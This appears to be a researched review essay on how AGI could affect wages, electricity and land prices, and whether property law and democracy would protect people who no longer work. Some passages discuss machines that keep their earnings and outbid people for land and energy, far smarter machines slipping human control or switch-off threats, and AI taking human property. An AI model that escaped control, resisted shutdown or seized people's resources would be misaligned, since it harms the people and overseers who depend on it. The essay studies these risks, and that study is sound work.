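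Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and accept that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. AI probably explains part of the gap, since the losses are worst where people use AI to replace tasks and the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Nobody can yet say how much. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), says the size of AI's total effect on jobs is also still unknown, because firms have not used AI for long or very widely.

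### Wages can rise for years before they fall

Even if AI had not harmed wages so far, that would be weak evidence about the long run, because wages could rise before they fall, as they do in Hanson's model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001).

Suppose a market report takes one hour of research and one hour of writing, and sells for $60. Someone who does both earns $30 an hour. Then software takes over the research for next to nothing, so the same person finishes a report every hour. Even if competition cuts the price to $45, their pay rises to $45 an hour. A few years later, software can also write the report for $4. Nobody will pay a person more than that for an hour of writing. If the cost of computing halves every two years, the wage falls to $2 and then $1.

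Cheap software can raise a worker's pay while it does half the job, then lower that pay once it can do the whole job. Hanson finds that wages could eventually fall as fast as computer prices, while the economy grows at least ten times faster than before.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Donghyun Suh describe the transition as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Automation leaves people with fewer tasks, which makes labour more plentiful in each of them. Accumulating capital has the opposite effect, because more machines and buildings let firms produce more, so they need more people for the tasks machines can't do.

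A hypothetical economy makes one product from ten tasks, each needing the same amount of work. It has 60 workers and 40 machines, and each worker or machine can do one unit of work a day. Machines can do four of the tasks and workers do the other six, so every task gets ten units a day. Engineers then enable the machines to do two more tasks.

- **If there are still 40 machines,** they can't cover all six tasks, so some people work alongside machines on the same tasks. No employer will pay a person more than the rent on a machine. Output stays the same.
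- **If firms have built 90 machines,** the machines put 15 units into each of their six tasks, and the workers put 15 into each of the other four. Output rises by half. If firms build any more machines, people become the scarce input and employers have to compete for them.

In the model, wages can keep rising forever if there are always harder tasks that only people can do. If human work has a maximum difficulty, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. Wages may also collapse earlier if automation gets too far ahead of capital. A long period of rising pay could therefore be followed by either further growth or a collapse.

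### A hundred times as many workers

Barnett's essay for Epoch AI starts where the race ends, with AGI that can do every job. Deploying it would be like adding an enormous number of workers to the economy. He uses a standard formula in which output depends on productivity (A), labour (L), capital (K) and land (W). Barnett leaves the exponents open, but suppose they are

Y = A × L^0.6 × K^0.3 × W^0.1

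In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals the output that one more worker would add:

wage = 0.6 × A × L^−0.4 × K^0.3 × W^0.1

The wage falls as labour increases and rises with more capital, land or productivity. The table shows what happens when machines multiply the workforce while the amount of land stays the same.

| Labour | Capital | Wage compared with before | Productivity increase that would restore it |
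|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | Unchanged | 16% | 6.3-fold |
| 100 times | 100 times | 63% | 1.6-fold |
| 10,000 times | 10,000 times | 40% | 2.5-fold |
| 1 million times | 1 million times | 25% | 4-fold |

The first row shows the short-run danger. The world's computing capacity doubles every few years, but doubling America's railways would take decades of planning and permits. If AI workers multiply much faster than the factories and roads they use, wages could fall very quickly.

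In the other rows, capital keeps up and only land limits production. The fall in wages is much gentler, and new technology could easily make up for it at first. AGI would also do research, so Barnett thinks wages might keep rising for many years after it arrives. But he doesn't think technology can improve forever. Growth of just 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, the scarcity of land pushes wages down.

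Before the Industrial Revolution, scarce farmland kept most people close to a subsistence wage, the lowest on which a person can stay alive. Wages couldn't stay below that level for long, because people died and the shortage of workers pushed wages back up. AGI would remove this floor because machines, like Hanson's ems (computer emulations of human brains), would work for any wage that covered their running costs.

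Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are personal guesses, not results from the model. He would make the 20-year estimate higher if he didn't expect some protection from laws that reserve work for people, customers who prefer dealing with humans, and a reluctance to let AGI govern or manage.

The long-run part of the argument depends heavily on how much land matters. With the exponents above and no new technology, labour and capital would have to multiply about ten-trillion-fold to bring a wage down from $60,000 to $3,000. If land's exponent were 0.3 and the other two added up to 0.7, an increase of about 22,000-fold would be enough. Nobody knows the right exponent for land in an economy that machines run. The speed at which labour and capital grow also matters. If both doubled every year, with the original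 exponents, productivity would have to grow by about 7% a year to keep wages level. In the United States it has usually grown by about 1% a year.

The economist Philip Trammell thinks full automation could raise or lower what wages can buy. If the yearly rent of a machine that can replace a worker drops from $50,000 to $5,000, the worker's pay drops to $5,000 as well. But machines also make the things the worker buys. If goods that used to cost $50,000 now cost $2,500, the worker can buy twice as much as before. If they cost $10,000, the worker can buy half as much. When only machines and labour are scarce, prices fall about as far as pay does, so the worker can buy about as much as before. Better technology increases that amount, and scarce land reduces it.

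### Trade without a living wage

People will always have a comparative advantage in something, as a common reply to Barnett points out, but like the lawyer's typing assistant, they might earn almost nothing from it. Their income would depend on what the machines' time was worth.

Suppose that in an hour a person can write two letters or make one medical diagnosis, while a machine can write 1,000 letters or make 10,000 diagnoses. The person's comparative advantage is in letters. But if the machine costs $1 an hour to run, it can write a letter for a tenth of a cent, so the person earns a fifth of a cent an hour by writing letters, which is still 20 times what they could earn from diagnoses.

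If compute were instead so scarce, and research so profitable, that the same hour of machine time cost $10,000, a machine-written letter would cost $10 and the person could earn $20 an hour. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics blogger Noah Smith argues that this kind of scarcity could let people keep well-paid work even if AI were better at all of it, because there would never be enough compute to do everything. Comparative advantage therefore determines only what work people would do, while their pay depends on the price of compute.

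Horses are the usual example of workers whose pay fell too low to live on. The economist Wassily Leontief predicted in 1983 that people would lose their importance in production, just as horses had lost theirs to tractors. According to *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), by the economic historian Gregory Clark, the number of working horses in Britain peaked at about 3.25 million in 1901. This was long after the railways arrived, because horses still hauled goods to and from the stations. By 1924 there were fewer than two million. Clark notes that there would have been work for all of them at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have paid for their feed.

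The timing fits Hanson's model well, since one machine made horses more useful and a later one replaced them. The comparison is weaker in other respects. Horses that lost their work pulling carts couldn't learn a new job, whereas people have moved into new work many times. AGI would take away that advantage. Horses also owned nothing, while people can have other income when their wages fail.

### Pay tied to the price of compute

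Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts from a similar point but is much more optimistic about wages. He assumes that people discover how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He divides work into two kinds.

**Bottleneck work** is work that an economy needs more of to keep growing. His examples include producing energy, feeding and sheltering people, delivering goods and advancing science. **Supplementary work**, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics, can stay at the same level without holding growth back. For example, an economy could become a thousand times larger with no more live music than today, though society might be duller.

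The number of people is limited, so a growing economy eventually has to use machines for all the bottleneck work, though people can still do some of it alongside them. If a machine would need $40 of compute an hour to do an engineer's hardest task, an engineer who does it saves the firm $40 an hour and earns that much. People in supplementary work earn less than the cost of replacing them. If replacing a hotel receptionist would take $60 of compute an hour, and plenty of people will do the job for $25, hotels have no reason to automate it.

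After that point, compute and human work simply add together:

output = A × (compute + human work measured in compute)

With AGI, computers can produce everything without people, whereas before it they produced very little on their own. Suppose one unit of compute produces output A, and all human work is equivalent to 10 units of compute. If the economy has 10 units of actual compute, people earn half of all income. If it has 990, they earn 1%, although their wages total 10A in both cases.

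Restrepo expects labour's share of income to approach zero for this reason. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18, which makes all those computers equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. He thinks capacity could eventually reach 10^54 operations a second. At that point, he argues, output would barely fall if half of all people stopped working.

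Wages can rise in an extension of the model where AI also does scientific research. Better technology makes each unit of compute more productive, and because a worker's pay is tied to compute, it rises too, though more slowly than output.

### Better off than when?

Restrepo also argues that AGI can't make workers as a group poorer. If a representative 1% of the workforce moved to a zone without AGI and went back to producing things the old way, they would produce as much per person as people did before AGI. If that were more than they earned outside the zone, the economy could increase its output by moving them there. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so they must earn at least as much outside the zone as they would inside.

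The argument applies only to workers' total earnings, so some people can still lose badly. Suppose a plumber and a translator each earned $50,000 before AGI, and now the plumber earns $120,000 and the translator $5,000. Their combined earnings have risen from $100,000 to $125,000. The translator would gladly move to the zone, but the plumber has no reason to go.

The argument's "before" is also an economy with no compute at all, not today's economy. Today's workers already use computers, and some are well paid because a machine does most of the job and only they can do the rest. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), replying to Restrepo in *Discussion*, therefore consider the benefit to workers "much less assured". They point out that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job. They add that the owners of AI might gain so much political power that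 workers no longer receive what their work is worth.

How people experience automation depends on what limits it. If AI can already do a task but needs too much compute, automation spreads gradually as compute gets cheaper. Workers have time to move to other tasks, and in Restrepo's model total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful but a better algorithm is needed, pay can change suddenly. For example, specialists might earn $200 an hour because their work is the last that machines can't do, and then $15 an hour once a new model can do it for that price.

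Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture of both, and perhaps a long wait. They cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper for many visual tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating them halved every year. They also note that the best AI had scored only 16% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of applying unfamiliar rules, when the average person scored 62%. But GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, so that test is no longer a reason to expect a long wait. The point about cost still stands, because an AI that can do a job may cost more than a person.

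### Whether machines can multiply everything

Barnett and Restrepo both expect a replaceable worker's pay to match the cost of the machine that could do the same work, but they differ over what happens to that cost as machines multiply. In Restrepo's main model, production needs only compute and human skill, so each new data centre adds as much output as the last and wages hold steady. In Barnett's, all machines share the same land, so each new one adds less output than the one before, and human wages fall with the value of the machines' work.

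Restrepo acknowledges that his argument about the zone fails if production needs other finite inputs, because people in the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. He thinks the damage would be limited, since AGI would also help expand the supply of energy and usable land. Thompson and colleagues are less confident. They mention rare earth minerals as a possible obstacle, and point out that for Restrepo's results to hold, AI would have to replace materials, space and energy as well as labour.

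His second answer is that people own the land. In an example that again uses Barnett's formula, output starts at 100, with 60 going to workers, 30 to owners of capital and 10 to landowners. Machines then multiply labour and capital by 100.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 6,310 |
| Human wages | 60 | 38 |
| Rent on land | 10 | 631 |
| Human wages and rent together | 70 | 669 |

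If people still own all the land, their combined income from work and land rises almost tenfold. Restrepo is right that AGI need not make humanity as a whole poorer, even when land is scarce. But a family that lives on wages and rents its home gets only the amount shown in the second row.

Better technology wouldn't fully solve this family's problem. In the same example, a 1.6-fold rise in productivity brings wages back to 60, so the family can buy as many ordinary goods as before. But it also raises land rent to 100 times its old level, so an hour's pay rents only a hundredth as much land.

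## Will machines outbid people for energy and land?

A family can get poorer in a growing economy if it spends much of its income on things in limited supply. Suppose it spends $1,500 a month on rent, $500 on food and power, and $1,000 on everything else. Machines then make everything else free, but the machines' owners want more land and energy, so rent, food and power double in price. The family's costs rise from $3,000 to $4,000 a month, although the economy produces far more than before.

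Land tends to go to whoever can earn the most from it. A hectare of American maize brings in roughly $2,000 a year. A hectare of solar panels can generate about a million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, worth $40,000 at 4 cents each. Panels cost much more than seed, but a solar company can often still offer the landowner more than a farmer can. If enough landowners accept, farmers grow less food and food prices rise.

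### What a kilowatt-hour is worth

An average American household pays around 18 cents per kWh for electricity. If a data centre rents out an AI chip for $2.25 an hour, and running and cooling the chip uses 1.5 kWh in that time, the data centre takes in $1.50 per kWh, about eight times what the household pays. These are rough figures for a widely used type of chip, and rental prices change quickly.

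Most of the $2.25 has to cover the chip and the building. If those cost $1.80 an hour, 45 cents is left for power, so the company breaks even at 30 cents per kWh. Nobody would build a new data centre if they expected to pay more than that. But a company that has already bought its chips loses less by running them than by leaving them idle, as long as power costs under $1.50 per kWh.

| Price per kWh | Household's monthly bill | Worth building a data centre? | Worth running an existing one? |
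|---|---|---|---|
| 18 cents | $162 | Yes | Yes |
| 30 cents | $270 | Breaks even | Yes |
| $1.00 | $900 | No | Yes |
| $1.50 | $1,350 | No | Breaks even |

New power plants can usually make money selling electricity at 10 cents per kWh or less, before delivery costs, so prices would normally stop rising long before they reached the most that data centres could pay. Data centres can therefore outbid households only while something stops companies from building enough plants and power lines.

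### A population race against machines

Korinek and Stiglitz end their 2017 paper with an extreme version of this competition, which they call a "Malthusian destiny". They imagine AI systems that keep what they earn and spend it on making more of themselves. Machines need energy, silicon and aluminium for this, and the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, whereas the amount of food and housing people need to raise the next generation has barely changed. Machines also keep getting better at the work that earns them money, so they can bid more and more for each hectare while most people's budgets shrink.

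At first, people would do well, because machines would make many goods cheaper and would mostly need things that people have little use for, such as silicon. Later, machines would need so much land and energy that ordinary people couldn't afford either, an outcome that Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment. Korinek and Stiglitz think the population could fall even without starvation, if many people had fewer children because they couldn't give them the space and education they wanted for them.

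The argument depends on machines owning their income. If people owned the machines as well as the land, humanity as a whole would still get richer, though many tenants might not. Korinek and Stiglitz think people could keep control of machines about as intelligent as themselves, partly by threatening to switch them off. They doubt this would work against far more intelligent machines, just as a two-year-old couldn't enforce property rights against adults.

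### Have data centres raised electricity bills?

Nothing like this race has begun, but data centres already compete with households for power. They used about 4.5% of American electricity in 2024 and could use 9% to 17% by 2030, according to projections cited by Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*

A new data centre can raise or lower household electricity bills. Suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year to maintain, however much power it delivers, and its customers buy 10 billion kWh. The price per kWh is 16 cents, made up of 10 cents for maintenance and 6 cents for fuel. A data centre then buys another 2 billion kWh, which cuts the maintenance share to 8.3 cents. If the grid has efficient plants to spare and the average fuel cost rises only to 7 cents, everyone's price falls to 15.3 cents. If it has to run its most expensive plants and the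 average fuel cost rises to 9 cents, the price rises to 17.3 cents.

Watten and colleagues estimate that doubling a state's data-centre capacity cut household electricity prices by 3.5%, with a plausible range of 1.4% to 12.1%. Companies may choose places where they expect cheap power, so a simple comparison of states could mislead. To address this, the researchers used the 1947 plan for America's interstate highways. Fibre-optic cables tend to follow those highways, so states with more planned highway attracted more data centres for reasons largely unrelated to today's power prices. But highways may also be linked to power prices in ways that the researchers' adjustments for population and economic output miss. When they instead compared each state with itself over time, the fall was only 0.3%. Two of the three researchers work for EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electricity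 companies.

In *Large-Load Electricity Customers and Spillovers on Household Prices*, Scalera, Bosetti and Pecci (2026) find a large rise instead. They also used fibre-optic cables, but studied individual utilities' service areas during the AI boom. A single very large data centre raised prices in these areas by 4%, and households were affected more than businesses. A state average could hide such local increases.

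Other studies find little or no effect. Garcia-Appendini, Mihet and Feher (2025), in *Is AI Trained on Public Money?*, detected no local effect between 2010 and 2023, though they warn that larger increases in demand could have one. *Rising Electricity Rates*, by the American energy think tank NCEA, summarises a University of Southern California study that linked a doubling of a utility's data-centre capacity to an increase of under $1 a month for a typical household. The increase was concentrated among cooperatives and city-owned utilities. This is only an association, since a fast-growing area may attract data centres and have rising prices for other reasons.

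Simulations can isolate the effect of demand more cleanly, but they depend on their assumptions. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, models which power plants would have run each hour without data centres. It estimates that by late 2025, data centres had added $0.50 to $2 per thousand kWh to the average wholesale price, the price at which generators sell power. If buyers passed all of this on, it would cost our household less than $2 a month. The increase was more than 10% in the region that includes northern Virginia, which has the country's densest cluster of data centres. Texas has the second most data centres, but it has built new supply so fast that they barely affected its prices.

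Kay and colleagues expect wholesale electricity prices in 2028 to be about 20% higher than they would be without data centres if construction is moderate, and 50% higher if companies build everything they have announced and run it constantly. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modelled 371 projects announced in Texas. If all were running by 2030, a household using 900 kWh a month would pay about $15 more in the summer season.

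| Study | Place and period | Effect on price |
|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | US states, 2015–24 | 3.5% lower for households when capacity doubles |
| Garcia-Appendini and colleagues | US local areas, 2010–23 | None detected |
| NCEA | US utilities, 2015–25 | 0.62% higher for households when capacity doubles |
| Kay and colleagues | US wholesale markets, 2021–25 | 2% to 6% higher |
| Scalera and colleagues | US utilities, AI boom | 13% higher with ten more data centres |
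| Zhou and colleagues | Texas, 2030 | 1.64 cents per kWh higher for households |

The results conflict less than they seem to, because most of the reassuring ones come from years when many grids had spare capacity, while the worrying ones come from crowded places, the AI boom or forecasts. So far, data centres have probably had little effect on the average American's electricity bill, but that is weak evidence of how they will affect bills on a grid that is running out of spare power plants.

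### Demand, grid rules and other causes

Masley points out in *Data centers & electricity* that American household electricity prices have risen 35% since 2020, but after inflation they have only returned to their 2017 level. Much of the rise has nothing to do with AI. Watten and colleagues note that California's prices rose by nearly 40% between 2021 and 2024, largely because of wildfire costs. Virginia's rose by about the average, although data centres use over a fifth of the state's power.

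The strongest case against data centres comes from the area run by PJM Interconnection, the grid operator for 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in a future year. Existing and planned data centres accounted for $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion cost of its last four main auctions, PJM's independent market monitor told Utility Dive. Part of what customers pay is for data centres that haven't been built. These made up $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion attributed to data centres in the December 2025 auction, Utility Dive reports.

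PJM's rules greatly increase the cost of extra demand, because every plant gets the same price. Suppose a grid has 100 plants that would each accept $1 million and needs five new ones that would each require $3 million. If all 105 get $3 million, the bill rises from $100 million to $315 million. If the grid ran a separate auction for new plants, it would pay only $115 million.

In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) blame this auction design and PJM's forecasts. They argue that PJM underestimates how well existing plants work in winter, and so overpaid by about $12 billion for 2025 to 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells its own model of the grid, so it has an interest in finding fault with PJM's. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission blames growing demand, plant closures and slow construction together. That seems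 right, because PJM would have needed far fewer new plants without data centres, and better rules would have greatly reduced what those data centres cost households.

Higher power prices also benefit generators. Kay and colleagues estimate that data centres increased generators' earnings above running costs by $12.6 billion between 2021 and 2025. Customers in areas with regulated monopolies should eventually get some of that back, but in competitive markets the generators' owners keep it.

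### Water and homes

Evidence on water and land is thinner. Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, compared American counties using old transport routes and fibre-network access points, which influenced where companies built data centres. The centres led to lasting increases in house prices and in water taken for public supply. Electricity prices rose later. Employment and wages also rose.

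A homeowner with a job in such a county probably gains, while a retired tenant pays the higher rent without earning the higher wage. House prices may also have risen more because people moved in for work than because data centres took up land. A wet county may be able to use more water without running short.

### The fight over data centres in 2026

The public has become much more hostile to data centres. In polls cited by NCEA, the share of respondents who blamed them for higher electricity prices rose from 28% in summer 2025 to 53% a year later. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, Bernard (2026) counted almost 400 new bills on data centres in state legislatures and Congress within 12 months. Only 11% of bills in the 2026 sessions dealt with new or bigger incentives to build, compared with 32% in his earlier count.

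In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year moratorium on very large new data centres, the first statewide one. Supporters of AI feared other states would follow (Long and Webb, 2026, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*). By December, a bill with strict rules for data centres was on its way to Hochul (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*). A county in Maryland has adopted a two-year moratorium, and Henrico Citizen's *Data center moratorium bills stack up ahead of Virginia legislative session* reports similar proposals in Virginia. In Illinois, talks have stalled on legislation to limit data centres' effects on water, energy and bills, and the legislation's last chance is a short session in January (Gopal, 2026, *Negotiations Over Illinois Data Center Regulations Stall*).

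A moratorium protects the local grid, but companies can build elsewhere. Boswall and colleagues say that many developers have already given up on PJM's area or plan to generate their own power. So a moratorium in New York may help households there but hurt those in the next state.

The main alternative is to let companies build but charge them for the grid they need. If a utility spends $100 million on power lines for a data centre that never opens, its other customers may have to pay. Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have therefore sought minimum bills or long-term contracts from large new users. In March, seven technology companies signed a White House pledge to protect other customers from higher bills. The House of Representatives then passed a bill that would require state regulators to consider charging data centres for the cost of their electricity (News From The States, *Trump likes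 data centers. Congress seems stuck*, 2026). But in September, Senate Democrats blocked the Ratepayer Protection Act, which they dismissed as political messaging (National Journal, *Democrats block Ratepayer Protection Act, leaving data-center policy uncertain*, 2026).

Who should pay for power lines that cross state borders is still in dispute. Lapp (2026), Maryland's consumer advocate, says his state's customers must pay $2 billion towards a $22 billion set of projects, mostly for data centres in other states. Advocates from five states complain that an order from the federal energy regulator didn't settle who pays for such upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

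It is too early to know how much these measures will save households, but charging for power lines can solve only part of the problem. In Zhou and colleagues' model of Texas, 68% of the increase in household costs comes from higher wholesale prices and 32% from power lines. Letting companies build gas plants beside their data centres helps more, cutting the increase from 1.64 cents to 0.92 cents per kWh, though it means burning more gas near people's homes.

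### Could cheap energy end the scarcity?

Optimists reply that high prices encourage people to produce more. American electricity demand grew for most of the second half of the 20th century while inflation-adjusted prices fell, and fast construction can still meet a great deal of new demand, as it has in Texas. Even failing to build might do limited damage nationally. In a 2035 scenario described by HEC Paris in which nobody builds new plants, higher electricity prices would cost other industries about $20 billion a year, or around 0.07% of America's 2023 output.

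Electricity supply may still lag behind demand for years. Gas turbines have long waiting lists, and transformers are scarce. *AI for AI* (2026) estimates that wholesale prices in Texas would roughly double within a decade if supply didn't respond, and shows why investors might hold back from building plants. Suppose a company owns ten plants that earn $10 million each, and an eleventh would lower the price of power enough to cut each plant's earnings by 5%. The new plant would earn $9.5 million, but the other ten would lose a total of $5 million, so the company would gain only $4.5 million. A newcomer would have a much stronger reason to build because it would gain the full $9.5 million.

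Whether machines outbid people for energy and land over several decades depends on how long machines keep multiplying. Solar panels on about 1% of American farmland could generate as much electricity as the whole country uses today. But the country's data centres more than doubled their electricity consumption in the five years to 2024. If it kept doubling every five years, it would match the country's total 2024 consumption in the mid-2040s and reach a hundred times that amount around 2080. Solar panels would then need more than all the farmland. Growth rarely continues that fast for so long, so this is a warning about compounding rather than a forecast.

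Korinek and Stiglitz accept that AI might remove one limit after another. They put humanity's energy use at about 0.1% of what Earth receives from the sun (it is probably nearer 0.01%) and note that far more energy is available beyond Earth. But companies would move their machines into space only when that became cheaper than buying land and power on Earth. The cost of moving to space would therefore cap land and energy prices on Earth, but people with little income might not be able to afford even the capped prices.

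### Reserving land, energy or income for people

Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that people could stop AI progress in time, so they suggest giving people a protected share of scarce resources, a kind of human "reservation" in an economy run by AI. Humans start out owning the land. If the law stopped them from selling it to machines, they could go on using it however high its price rose. People can't reuse energy as they can land, so they would need permanent rights to a regular supply.

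The ban on selling exists because people would be tempted to sell. Machines could offer a high price because they could earn more from the land, and people may be less patient than machines. A family might sell its land for $500,000, spend the money within twenty years and then be unable to afford rent anywhere.

But a complete ban on sales would also hurt some households. If each household had a right to 900 kWh a month and power sold for $1.50 per kWh, that right would be worth $1,350 a month. A household that needed medicine more than air conditioning should be able to sell some of its electricity. A better rule might let people sell a month's allowance but never the permanent right. The plan also needs to start from a fair distribution, because many households own no land to protect.

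Korinek and Stiglitz's alternative is a regular income that rises with the price of scarce resources. An ordinary inflation adjustment could fail badly. In the example of the family whose rent, food and power costs doubled, everything else became free, so average prices might well have fallen. A payment tied to that average would shrink just as the family needed another $1,000 a month. The payment should instead follow the cost of housing, food and power. A land tax could help fund it.

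An income of this kind is more flexible than a reservation and would reach tenants too. But the government would have to keep raising it, possibly against the wishes of those who paid the tax. A reservation would require the government to act less often, but it would keep valuable land from whoever could earn the most from it. Korinek and Stiglitz admit that all these protections depend on very intelligent machines respecting people's property rights.

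## Would ownership, law and the vote protect people who no longer work?

A woman who retires with a flat and a share fund keeps them because other people uphold her claims. The land registry lists her as the owner, a court would evict a squatter, and the fund has to pay her dividends by law. None of these institutions depends on her work. Every plan for living on dividends, a basic income or a reserved share of land assumes that such claims would still be upheld if nobody's work mattered. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* sets aside the case in which AI systems ignore human property rights, because no tax or payment would then help.

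People could also lose their property without anyone breaking the law. A parliament can stop paying a benefit it once promised, or tax land so heavily that its owners have to sell. Owners therefore depend on voters and officials as well as the police.

### Why machines might respect human property

In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), Hanson argues that people should worry less about robots' values than about whether robots obey the law. He compares people to retirees choosing a new country, who have few skills to sell, so they look for cheap goods and a low risk of robbery and needn't care much about the locals' values. He argues that people could live comfortably on their "retirement income" for a long time if robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protected people.

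Robots might be able to change that law and take everything. Hanson replies in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* that most people today could rob a minority, such as everyone over 100, but don't. The robbery would be hard to organise, and victims who lived and worked among everyone else would hear of the plan early and could propose robbing another group instead. Once a majority had robbed one group, every other small group would fear being next. Hanson therefore wants robots to trade and borrow through the same institutions as people, and advises against treating them as property.

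In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi (2026) extends this to a world in which human labour is worthless. He puts Alaska's wealth at about $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could strip Alaskans of their rights and take it. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody would then trust that their property was safe anywhere in America, and people would stop investing. If AI systems owned property too, they would have the same reason to leave people's property alone.

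These comparisons are less reassuring than they look, because retirees and Alaskans have protections that people might lack among machines. Most workers expect to retire, so voting to rob retirees would hurt them later, whereas machines will never become human. Alaskans elect senators and have relatives in other states. Robbing one group makes others fear being next only if they resemble the victims, and machines could distinguish very clearly between themselves and people.

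Assadi answers that most clear divisions between groups don't lead to war, and that AI systems will probably join mixed organisations gradually instead of forming a separate society. But he concedes that property law wouldn't restrain a single AI that had outgrown all the others, or AI systems that could coordinate so well that they no longer needed property rules. He gives a 5–10% chance of AI improving its own software explosively, which could produce that single dominant AI, but this is a personal estimate based on very noisy data.

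*Might law save us from uncaring AI* starts from the premise that theft pays if the thief's better use of the property is worth more than the cost of taking it. Trade reduces the gain from theft, because the thief could rent the property instead. Suppose a family's field would earn a machine $40,000 a year, and the family would rent it out for $30,000. The machine can already earn $10,000 by renting, so theft would gain it only the $30,000 in rent. But if competition for land pushed the rent up to $300,000, the gain from theft would be ten times as large, so people's property would need more protection as it became more valuable.

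### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine think in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that people would be at risk even if humans still ran every government and company. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because they need them. People bring in money and can affect who holds power by voting or threatening to revolt. A good school brings in revenue for a government that taxes wages, because the pupils will earn more and pay more tax. If most of the government's revenue came from AI companies, the school would only cost it money. Parents might still prefer human teachers, but somebody would have to pay the teachers' wages.

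The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries with a lot of oil or minerals to grow slowly and stay poor. Political scientists call a country that lives mainly on income from these resources a rentier state. Its rulers need enough workers to get the oil to port, but gain little from educating everyone else.

Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be worse than the resource curse. Oil states have a reason to develop other industries because oil runs out, and they still need people as soldiers and officials. AI doesn't run out, and it could do those jobs too.

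Their example of the Democratic Republic of Congo is weak. They point out that the country has over $24 trillion of untapped minerals, while nearly three quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But a government earns nothing from minerals still in the ground, and the country has suffered long wars.

### What oil did to governments

Drago and Laine quote a more useful comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person, and each had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

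Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they fear losing power. Oman's Sultan Qaboos took over during a rebellion in the south, so he had a strong reason to win people over. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of rebellion would have this effect on a government with advanced AI, because it could use the AI to detect plots and autonomous drones to fight rebels.

Norway instead had the protection of a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil. Its public fund now holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with strong democracies did not.

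Researchers disagree about how general the resource curse is. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over time instead of comparing them with one another, and found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. Bad government may cause dependence on oil, rather than result from it, because little else develops in a badly governed country.

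Alaska shows how a democracy can weaken a promise without abolishing it. The state has no personal income tax and has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Its constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the payment, and residents received $1,022 each instead of about $2,050. The cut went through even though nearly every voter lost money, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year.

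Norway and Alaska are better guides than Congo to what AI might do in rich democracies, where elections and courts are already in place. But the comparison has two large weaknesses. First, Norwegians and Alaskans still work, and their governments still need them. Only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue comes from oil, and no government has ever had a population it didn't need at all. Second, oil states usually own the oil, while private companies own the leading AI systems. A government would have to tax those companies or buy shares in them before it could copy Norway.

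Even generous payments might leave people in a weak position. In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, the blogger jesswhittles points out that basic income gives jobless people money, which isn't the same as power.

### Owners who stopped mattering

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that landed aristocracies in general, like the English one in Duvenaud's comparison, lost their position. It says that within 100 to 200 years they had minor influence at best, and that in many countries the change was peaceful.

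In Britain, landowners kept their legal rights and still lost much of their land. Cheap American grain cut farm rents from the 1870s. Parliament introduced an estate duty in 1894 with a top rate of 8%, which had risen to 80% by 1949. By then every adult could vote, and landowners were a tiny minority. Many heirs had to sell land to pay the tax.

Some aristocrats stayed very rich, especially those who owned land in London instead of farms. What people own may therefore matter as much as whether the law protects it. Trammell points out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that ordinary savers can't buy directly into some private AI firms that are open to the very rich, so a family could keep every share in its pension fund and still miss most of the gains.

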